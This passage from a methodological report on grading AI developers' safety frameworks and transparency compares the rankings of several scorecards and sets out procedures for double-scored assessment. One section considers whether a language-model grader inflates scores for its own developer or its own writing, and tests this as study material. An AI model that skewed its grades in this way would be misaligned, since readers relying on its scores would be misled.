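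Developers also retire old models, which may make a grade impossible to repeat. *aipsy-judge* avoided this problem by training a small model that runs on the project's own computers and doesn't change. An open-weight model would also avoid this problem, though possibly with lower quality.

Written scoring rules help limit the effect of switching to a new model version. In the clinical-notes study, two successive models from one family graded the importance of the same facts without a written rubric, and their kappa was 0.177, barely better than chance. With a rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662. The entire difference can't be attributed to the rubric, because the second test used other models and more facts, but models from different families would normally be expected to agree less.

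Rewording the prompt can change how severely a model grades without making it more accurate. Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", which reduced its leniency but made it worse on their three other measures. Fox and colleagues tried a similar change on 300 medical texts, telling the model to check that a text was complete as well as correct. The model became stricter but no better at telling flawed texts from correct ones. The share of flawed texts it flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of correct texts it flagged rose from 52.8% to 72.9%.

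Tuning a prompt to match human scores is risky when there are few scores. Fox and colleagues used a program to rewrite one of their prompts. The new version beat the old one by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the old one on 47 new consultations. A team that tunes its prompt on a handful of human-scored model reports should publish its agreement with human scores on reports it didn't use for tuning.

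### Models that grade their own developer

One concern about having a Claude model grade Anthropic's documentation is that models prefer their own writing, and developers may use their own models to draft reports. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI answers to business questions, cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues on models that inflate the scores of their own output. In that study's results, a model rater ranked four AI models in the same order as people did but spread their scores further apart. Fable 5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.50 points in the human scores and by 1.09 in the model's. A rater that used more of the scale would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show favoritism.

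A model might also favor its developer by name. The Transparency Index trial offers a little evidence on this, because the agent ran on Claude and Anthropic was one of the six companies. The agent found more information than it missed for Anthropic, but also for four of the other five companies. This result doesn't suggest favoritism, though the trial wasn't designed to detect it.

A better test for favoritism would have models from two developers grade both developers' reports. Suppose a Claude grader gives Anthropic 60 points and OpenAI 55, while a GPT grader gives them 54 and 53. The Claude grader scores Anthropic six points higher than the GPT grader does, and OpenAI two points higher. If one grader were simply stricter, the two gaps would be equal, so the four-point difference between them could be favoritism by either grader or both. Telling which would require human scores for the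 same reports. Removing company names would be simpler, but a model could probably recognize most developers from the names of their policies and tests.

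## When different graders assess the same companies

Few graders publish their raters' individual scores, so a reader who wants a second opinion usually has to compare one organization's results with another's. Two organizations ranking the same developers in the same order is reassuring, though both may have relied on the same evidence. Rankings may also differ because the organizations graded different things.

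### SaferAI and the AI Safety Index

Percentages and letter grades have no common scale, but a reader can still compare the orders they produce. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a company's ranks under the two graders, and *n* is the number of companies. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

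The table compares SaferAI's scores, from Stelling and colleagues, with the letter grades the Future of Life Institute published for safety frameworks in July 2026. The ranks cover only these five companies.

| Company | SaferAI score | Rank | AI Safety Index grade | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | B- | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | C- | 4 | 1 |
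| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | D | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Only Google DeepMind and Meta change places.

That swap means very little. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on three of SaferAI's four parts, but Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would be narrowly ahead. The Index's reviewers choose their own weights, so they could accept all of SaferAI's part scores and still rank the two companies in the opposite order.

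Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as small. If SaferAI had put OpenAI first, ρ would have been 0.8, and if it had instead put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, ρ would have been 1. The two graders agree only on a coarser order, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, Google DeepMind and Meta in the middle and xAI last. Even xAI's place depends on its score of 5% for risk treatment in SaferAI's scheme, since xAI matched Google DeepMind on risk identification and risk analysis and beat it on governance.

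### Why 0.9 is weak confirmation

Five companies are too few to show much. Of their 120 possible orders, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with SaferAI's order, so a random order would match that closely about 4% of the time.

The dates also differ, and the two graders read different versions of Anthropic's framework. Repeating the calculation with the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 gives a ρ of 0.87, while its December 2025 grades give 0.58. (Companies with the same letter share an average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.) In December the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and Meta and xAI a D+ each. SaferAI's scores are the same in all three comparisons, so the differences in ρ come from changes in the panel's grades. The institute says that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026,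 and those would be a closer match in date than the scores in the paper.

More seriously, the two graders did not work separately. The Index's four items on safety frameworks are the same as the four parts of SaferAI's assessment, and SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the institute. The reviewers did all the scoring themselves, but if SaferAI had overlooked a commitment in Google DeepMind's framework, the institute's staff could easily have overlooked it too. Both grades would then be too low, and the correlation would look as good as before. The 0.9 correlation is therefore closer to a measure of agreement between raters who share evidence than to a measure of reproducibility by another team.

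Graders often borrow from each other in this way. The Index also uses safety research tracking from AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, and Mamirov and colleagues used the Transparency Index as a baseline for the AI Transparency Atlas. When several graders agree about a company, their assessments may therefore not be independent evidence.

Adding easy cases would also make the correlation look better. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, and SaferAI didn't grade them. If SaferAI had given each of them zero, ρ across nine companies would be 0.95, even though it would have assessed no additional frameworks.

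Rank correlation also ignores how high the scores are. SaferAI gave Anthropic about a third of the available marks, while the Index's panel gave it a B-. SaferAI measures frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues call that benchmark aspirational. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's framework is good enough would get quite different impressions from the two grades, even if both graders ranked the companies in the same order.

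### The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The transparency scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from Stanford CRFM, those for Meta and Mistral from Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and those for the other companies from Wan and colleagues. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower totals for Anthropic and Meta, but using them would not change the order of the companies.

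| Company | Transparency Index | Rank | AI Safety Index | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. Fewer than one in 40 random orders would match this well. But most of the agreement comes from both graders putting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three. Among the other five companies, ρ is only 0.2.

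DeepSeek accounts for half of the total, and without it ρ would be 0.93. Its transparency score is relatively high because it discloses a lot about how it built its model. It earned four of the nine points for computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. The AI Safety Index has no item on computing power or training data, so these disclosures do little to raise DeepSeek's grade there.

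The disagreement is even clearer when DeepSeek is compared with Alibaba. Wan and colleagues gave the two companies the same score on 88 of 100 items. Of the other 12, DeepSeek earned nine and Alibaba three. Yet the Index's panel put Alibaba well ahead, by 0.87 to 0.47. One reason is current harms, where Alibaba got a C- and DeepSeek a D-. That grade depends partly on how safely a company's model behaves on standard tests. The Transparency Index doesn't measure this, and a company that discloses more can easily have a model that does worse on those tests.

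The order of Google and OpenAI reverses for a similar reason. On the Transparency Index's ten items about a model's risks and its built-in mitigations, OpenAI earned seven points and Google three. Google's overall lead came from other topics, such as how it acquires training data.

The Transparency Index agrees slightly less closely with the AI Safety Index's grades for information sharing (ρ = 0.75) than with its overall scores, even though information sharing sounds closer to what the Transparency Index measures. The information-sharing domain covers matters such as incident reporting, voluntary codes, lobbying and whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. It overlaps with the Transparency Index on a few topics, including system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), but the two mostly cover different information.

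The gap in dates doesn't seem to be the main cause of the differences. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came out in the same month as the Transparency Index and shares seven companies with it. For those seven, ρ between the two indexes is 0.71 with the December Safety Index scores and 0.75 with the July 2026 ones.

The comparison also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers for transparency, because the AI Safety Index focuses on companies with the most capable models. The correlation of 0.79 therefore doesn't show whether the most transparent companies would also get the best safety grades.

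### Meta at 5% and 21%

Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall. SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. The two graders' scores for Meta differ by 16 points. Their scores for Google DeepMind match only by coincidence, since the percentages are shares of different totals.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on what frameworks explicitly commit companies to do. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and earned 41% for risk modeling, the highest of any company. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down. Other graders also count safety research and model reports.

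AI Lab Watch's categories support this explanation. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta zero for both. Both graders' scores for Meta could be right, because a company can write fairly specific commitments and still do little of the other work that AI Lab Watch counts.

The graders disagree on whether more disclosure is better. Stein-Perlman says companies should share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but not some research on making models more capable. The Transparency Index gives points for describing a model's architecture and releasing its training code. A company that published these details could gain points on the Index for something Stein-Perlman discourages.

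### xAI at 80% and 14%

Graders differ most on xAI. Mamirov and colleagues scored it near 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last.

The two teams probably graded different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, using a report on public information that they prepared in May and June 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model report for Grok 4.1 and describe it as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. xAI published that report in November 2025, too late for Wan and colleagues to use in their first round of scoring. But Mamirov and colleagues don't say which xAI models produced the 80%, so the effect of the new report is unknown.

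The choice of items can't by itself explain the gap. xAI earned 14 points: four for its release process, three each for its policies on model behavior and acceptable use, two for safeguards in products and for outside developers, and one each for capabilities and computing power. It earned nothing on the ten items about risks and the mitigations built into the model. The Atlas puts 49% of its weight on critical risks, safety evaluation and mitigation. Without any of those 49 points, xAI could have scored at most 51%, so it needed at least 29 of them to reach 80%. Moving weight from training data to safety would have hurt the company if the raters had judged its safety disclosures as Wan and colleagues did.

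Access to private information can't explain the gap either. Mamirov and colleagues contrast their use of public sources with the Transparency Index's reliance on developers. But xAI did not submit a report in 2025, so both teams graded the company from public material, though they searched for it differently.

The standards for earning credit were different. The Transparency Index gives no partial credit, and its item on risk evaluation requires a developer to test before release and publish the results at release. The Atlas has a middle label for superficial statements and no rule about timing. A developer that published some test results late could score well in the Atlas but get a zero on that item in the Transparency Index.

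Scoring errors may account for the rest. Nobody has checked the Atlas's labels against human scores, and the Atlas also places Anthropic and Meta near 80%. In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave these two companies 46 and 31. The Atlas therefore hardly separates three companies whose Transparency Index scores span 32 points. The best test would be to have people score the Grok 4.1 report with both sets of items.

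Even if the 80% were accurate, it would not conflict with the D- that the AI Safety Index's panel gave xAI for risk assessment in July 2026. The panel objected to missing tests of whether xAI's models can automate AI research, and to thresholds that did not affect release decisions. A model report can describe its tests in detail without showing that the developer ran the right ones or acted on the results.

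### Different questions or unreliable scoring?

A correlation below 1 can't show by itself why two graders disagree. If the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index measured the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.79, their expected correlation would also be 0.79. Two perfectly reliable graders who measured different things could produce the same figure. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the items in each index.

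Differences in what the graders measure explain DeepSeek's fall from fourth to seventh and most of the gap between Meta's two percentages. Google DeepMind and Meta trade places in the framework grades because they are nearly tied, which is a reason not to rely on their exact order but isn't evidence of careless scoring. Among these results, unreliable scoring is a leading explanation only for xAI's 80%, and even there the change of model could explain much of the gap.

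Showing that scoring is unreliable requires two graders who asked the same question about the same document and gave different answers. The AI Safety Index can't provide such a case because its reviewers grade whole domains, but SaferAI and the Transparency Index both publish scores for each item. Both cover risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer would add safeguards or hold back a model. Wan and colleagues found that xAI disclosed none. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but that the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Two raters might therefore have scored xAI differently without either making a mistake, if one read the draft and the other read the final version.

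## Running a double-scored assessment and reporting its uncertainty

A team can prevent mix-ups like the one over xAI's draft and final frameworks by giving all raters the same files. Other disagreements require clearer rules, and some will remain whatever the team does, so the team also has to measure those. Two established practices cover much of this work.

Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on what they publish about free expression and privacy, describes a seven-step process in its *Methods & Standards*. One group of researchers collects data and gives preliminary scores, a second group fact-checks them, and staff resolve any differences. Staff then check each item across all companies, send the results to the companies for comment, repeat the cross-company check and calculate final scores. Like SaferAI's reviewers, the second group starts from existing scores,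 so the process doesn't measure how well independent scorers agree.

The other practice comes from health research. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), based on guidelines that Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published in 2011, lists 15 things that a study of rater agreement should report, but it doesn't explain how to grade a document. The eight steps below combine the two practices with methods from content analysis and medical reviews.

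### 1. Freeze and archive the evidence set

The team sets a cutoff date, saves every document it will use and gives all raters the same copies. Otherwise raters may disagree only because a developer edited a page between their visits. Ranking Digital Rights tells companies its cutoff date well in advance and ignores anything they publish after that date. According to its *Score changes since 2022*, X released a transparency report in September 2024, a month after the cutoff. The report didn't count, and X's score fell by 14.62 points.

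The team should archive its sources rather than only list links, because pages change. Ranking Digital Rights' *Collecting your data* recommends the Wayback Machine, a free tool that saves a web page as it looked on a given day. The team should also keep its own copies of model reports and safety frameworks, labeled by version.

Gaps in a shared archive affect every rater, so before the team closes it, someone who didn't do the original search should do a new one for a few items. If this search finds documents that would change a score, or if raters later cite documents outside the archive, the evidence set wasn't ready.

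### 2. Write decision rules with borderline examples

Ranking Digital Rights has written guidance for each of its 58 indicators, with examples of how earlier evidence translated into scores. The most useful examples are close calls, since raters rarely need help with obvious cases. One item in the Transparency Index asks whether a developer discloses which outside organizations evaluated its model before release. A team using a similar item might adopt these rules:

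| What the developer published | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| It worked with "outside experts", unnamed | No | Organizations must be named |
| Two named testers "among others" | No | The list must be complete |
| All testers named, but only in a blog post | Yes | Any document in the evidence set counts |
| No outside organization tested the model | Yes | A clear negative answers the question |

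Another team could reasonably reverse any of these rulings, but all raters within a team need to use the same ones.

The rules should also distinguish a zero for finding no disclosure from a zero for finding an inadequate one. Ranking Digital Rights records "no disclosure found" when researchers find nothing, and "no" when a company addresses the subject without disclosing what the item asks for. Neither earns credit, but the first could result from a failed search, while the second is a judgment about a passage that anyone can reread. In the 2024 Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues similarly marked disclosures that were useful but not sufficient for a point.

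Raters should write a short reason for every score. If those reasons rely on principles that are not in the rules, the rules are incomplete.

### 3. Pilot on documents outside the final sample

Two raters then practice applying the rules to model reports that the team won't grade, such as last year's, and discuss every difference in their scores. If they practiced on the real sample, they would remember how they had settled each dispute, and their later agreement would look better than it was.

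Three pilot reports, including one with few disclosures, are enough to find the worst items. If raters disagreed at the same 10.6% rate on every item, they would dispute only about three items in 100 on two or more reports. If they dispute more items than that on two or more reports, some questions need rewriting.

The team should also choose its statistics now. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, describe a student who asked for help after collecting all the data for a study of heart arteries. Two raters had assessed 2,625 stained samples under a microscope, a third had used a different imaging method, and nobody had measured anything twice. The third rater's scores differed greatly from the others', but the design made it hard to tell whether the person or the method was responsible. As far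 as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement results never appeared. A team that had people score some companies and a language model score the rest would have the same problem.

If agreement in the main round is clearly lower than in the pilot, the pilot documents were probably too easy, or the team had fitted its rules too closely to them.

### 4. Score independently

Each rater records a score, the supporting passage and a reason, without seeing the other's work. *Cluster randomized trials of individual-level interventions were at high risk of bias*, a review of medical trials, is a good model. One reviewer read every trial report, and a second reviewer, chosen at random from four, read it separately. They compared answers only after both had finished. The team also shuffled the reports, which keeps a gradual change in strictness from looking like a difference between the reports.

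GRRAS asks researchers to report blinding, meaning what they hid from the raters. Removing the names of a company, its models and its policies can hide the company's identity in a short passage. This rarely works for a whole model report, and heavy editing could remove evidence. The team can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the company. If they usually guess correctly, the team shouldn't describe the scoring as blind.

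Last year's scores are easier to hide from raters. In Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*, which involved more than 30 researchers, the first task was to verify the previous year's results. This saves time when policies seldom change, but it encourages raters to keep the old scores.

Near-identical wording in two raters' reasons, or a sudden rise in agreement partway through, suggests that they have been talking.

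### 5. Calculate agreement before any discussion

The team locks both sets of scores and calculates agreement from them before adjudication erases the disagreements. In *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry*, two reviewers used the GRRAS checklist as a grading scheme, scoring from 0 to 2 how completely each study reported the checklist's 15 items. They calculated percent agreement before discussing their differences.

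The totals can hide a badly worded item. If disagreements occurred by chance at the 2025 Transparency Index's rate, fewer than one item in 100 would be in dispute at five or more of 13 companies. The team should clarify any item disputed at that many companies and score it again for every company, while still publishing the original agreement figure.

The other problem is that one rater may be stricter. If neither is, each rater should have said yes in about half of that edition's 138 disagreements. A split of 81 to 57 or more lopsided would happen by chance only about one time in 20, assuming the disagreements are independent.

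### 6. Adjudicate and record the reason

Medical reviewers often discuss a disagreement and consult a third person if they can't settle it. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) plan to do this in their review, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*. Discussion is quick when one rater has overlooked a passage, because the other can point to it. It is less trustworthy when raters read a rule differently, since the more senior or stubborn person may prevail. A third rater who doesn't know who gave which score is a better judge of those cases.

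A third rater's score always produces a majority on a yes-or-no item, and it adds little work. Having a third rater score all 138 disputed items in 2025 would have increased the number of judgments by only about 5%.

For each dispute, the team should record whether a rater overlooked evidence, read the rule differently, applied a different standard or made a clerical error. An entry such as "discussed and agreed" doesn't explain why the raters differed. Frequent oversights suggest that the evidence needs better organization, and frequent differences in reading suggest that the rules need revision. If one rater wins nearly every dispute, the team should check whether that person is more careful or just more persuasive.

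Settling a dispute often creates a new rule, which the team then has to apply to companies it has already scored. Ranking Digital Rights does this through its cross-company checks.

### 7. Re-score a sample later

A few weeks later, each rater rescores a random sample without seeing the earlier scores. This measures each rater's repeatability, which comparing raters can't. Gerke and colleagues suggest a design that measures both repeatability and agreement between raters with less scoring. One of two raters, chosen at random for each case, scores it twice, and the other scores it once.

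Someone other than the original graders should check a sample of the final scores. In *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications*, two people coded each article and agreed on the answers, then another person recoded a random 10% of the articles. The agreed answers were wrong 3% to 5% of the time, depending on the field. The checker skipped one question in two fields for lack of expertise. A grader without a biology background should likewise let someone else judge whether a bioweapons test is adequate.

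In a grading round of 1,300 scores, a 10% sample is 130. If the checker found five errors in the sample, the estimated error rate would be 3.8%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a high error rate, but it can't show that errors are rare. It should include a few items from every company, because checking a hundred scores from one company gives little information about the others.

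If most of the changes go in one direction, the raters' standard has shifted, and the team should score the earliest companies again.

### 8. Log changes after company responses separately

Ranking Digital Rights considers changing a score only if the company points to a public document that supports the change and existed by the cutoff. The Transparency Index also accepts new disclosures. Either policy can work if the team publishes each company's total before and after the company's response and gives a reason for every change. The log of changes should separate corrections of raters' mistakes from new disclosures and changes to the rules.

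Comparisons between years also need to separate changes in scoring from changes in company policy. For its 2025 edition, Ranking Digital Rights re-scored a small number of 2022 results under refined criteria and stated that these adjustments didn't reflect changes in company policy.

Companies have more reason to contest an undeserved zero than to report an undeserved point, so their corrections will tend to push scores up even if the raters' original mistakes were balanced. A log in which every correction favors the company is a warning sign, and the team should review a sample of the uncontested points.

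### How much to double score, and with whom

The main burden of double scoring is time. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preparing Your Research* suggests allowing about an hour for the first assessment of each indicator, and longer for beginners. At that rate, one rater would need 1,300 hours to score 13 companies on 100 items, and two would need 2,600 between them. The real figure should be lower, because a Ranking Digital Rights indicator contains several questions and raters who share an archive don't repeat the search. Initial scoring for the 2025 Transparency Index took July and August, and the whole edition took a year.

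Medical research gives some idea of the benefit. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an experiment in which Buscemi and colleagues used reports of 30 clinical trials to compare two people extracting data independently with one person whose work a second person checked. Independent extraction produced fewer errors (a 21.7% difference in error rates) but took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method barely changed the combined results of the six analyses that used these data. A company's total score may also change little, because some errors cancel, but every error remains visible in a table of item scores.

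Experience is not a safe substitute for a second rater. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people working alone had an error rate of about 30% regardless of experience, counting even small discrepancies. However, the paper's own team found more errors among less experienced people in its pilot data.

Double scoring a sample is enough to estimate agreement. If the 2025 team had double scored a random fifth of its items, its 89.4% agreement rate would have had a margin of error of about 3.7 points. But it would have found only about 28 of the 138 disagreements. A grader who publishes scores for individual items should therefore double score all of them. If money is short, it may be better to ask fewer questions. The Ranking Digital Rights guide also warns against trying to cover too many indicators.

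The choice of raters depends on what the agreement figure is supposed to show. Gerke and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether they care about particular raters or a wider population of them. To claim that anyone could follow the rules and get the same grade, the team needs outside raters. As a compromise, team members can score everything while an outsider, trained only on the written rules, scores a sample. If the outsider agrees with the members less often than they agree with each other, the members are probably relying on something they haven't written down.

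A team with more than two raters should divide the work by item rather than by company, so that the same mix of strict and lenient raters grades every company.

### What 10.6 disagreements do to a total

Each disagreement on a yes-or-no item moves two raters' totals one point apart or one point closer together. If each of the 10.6 disagreements per company in 2025 was equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √10.6, or about 3.3 points. If one rater was always stricter, the totals differ by 10.6 points.

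Suppose rater A gives one company 45 points and another company 40. What rater B would find depends on how the disagreements arise:

| Pattern of disagreement | Effect on the five-point lead |
|---|---|
| Random, item by item | B reverses the order about one time in seven |
| Random, in groups of five items | B reverses the order nearly one time in three |
| B always stricter and scores both companies | The lead stays at 5, but both totals fall by 10.6 |
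| B always stricter and scores only the leader | The lead becomes a deficit of 5.6 |

In the first row, the disagreements at both companies affect the lead, so its standard deviation is √21.2, or 4.6 points. The second row covers cases where overlooking one document changes the scores on five items at once, which raises the standard deviation to 10.3 points. The last row shows why different people shouldn't score different companies. With the roles reversed, a five-point lead would appear as 15.6 points.

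Real raters usually fall between random disagreement and constant strictness. If A said yes in 60% of the disputes, A's total would be about 2.1 points higher on average, with random variation around that figure. A team that has kept its first-round scores can calculate the actual difference directly.

Adjudication reduces the uncertainty because the final total lies between the lowest and highest totals the disputed items allow. Even if the team settled every dispute by tossing a coin, the total would have a standard deviation of only half of 3.3, or 1.6 points. A company with 45 points would then have a 95% range of about 42 to 48. Its five-point lead over a company with 40 points would have a range of 0.5 to 9.5, which barely excludes zero. Careful adjudication should be more accurate than a coin toss, but grouped errors would widen the range.

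A published range should use each company's own number of disputes. With four disputes, the standard deviation is 1 point, and with 20 it is 2.2. The range covers only disagreement between these raters about this evidence. It doesn't account for documents that both raters missed or points that companies gain by replying.

### Testing a language model before it scores

Pittelkow and colleagues exclude data on the reliability of automated systems from the review that will inform the GRRAS update, so teams that use model raters will probably have to adapt the guidance themselves.

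The test needs items that two people have scored independently and then adjudicated, taken from documents the team didn't use to write its prompt. The team should compare the model's scores with each person's scores as well as with the adjudicated ones, because an adjudicated score is easier to match than an individual's.

The team should also report results separately for items where the information is present and where it is absent. Suppose a company deserves 40 points out of 100, and a model gets 39 of the 40 yeses and 51 of the 60 noes right. Its 90% accuracy looks comparable to 89.4% agreement between two people. But it missed one point and awarded nine undeserved ones, so its total is eight points too high. The team can also delete the passage that earned a point from a copy of the document and run the model again. If the model still awards the point, it isn't relying on that evidence.

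Requiring the model to quote a passage for every "yes" answer makes this easier to check. A simple program can confirm that the quotation exists in the archive, though a person still has to judge whether the quotation answers the question.

Running the model several times on the same documents shows which scores are unstable, and people should score those items instead. Stability alone is not evidence that the other scores are accurate. The team should fix the model version, prompt and settings before the main round, and repeat the whole test if any of them changes. If the developer withdraws the model halfway through, the team should either score every company again with the replacement, or score the remaining items by hand and double score enough of the earlier ones to measure the difference between model and human scores.

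### What a published grade should disclose

A reader who wants to check a grade needs the following:

- The cutoff date and an archived list of documents, with versions.
- Every item, its decision rule and its borderline examples.
- Who the raters were, how the team trained them, whether they wrote the items and any ties to the companies. Wan and colleagues, for instance, disclose that one team member took a role at Google in October 2025.
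- Which items had two independent scores, and what the team hid from the raters.
- First-round agreement for each company and item, including who said yes in each dispute, with a measure of uncertainty.
- Final item scores with reasons, and how the team settled disputes.
- Results of any later re-scoring.
- Totals before and after company responses, with a reason for each change.
- An error range for each total, and the pairs of companies it can't separate.
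- For a language model, the exact version, prompt, settings and test results, including its error rate on absent information.
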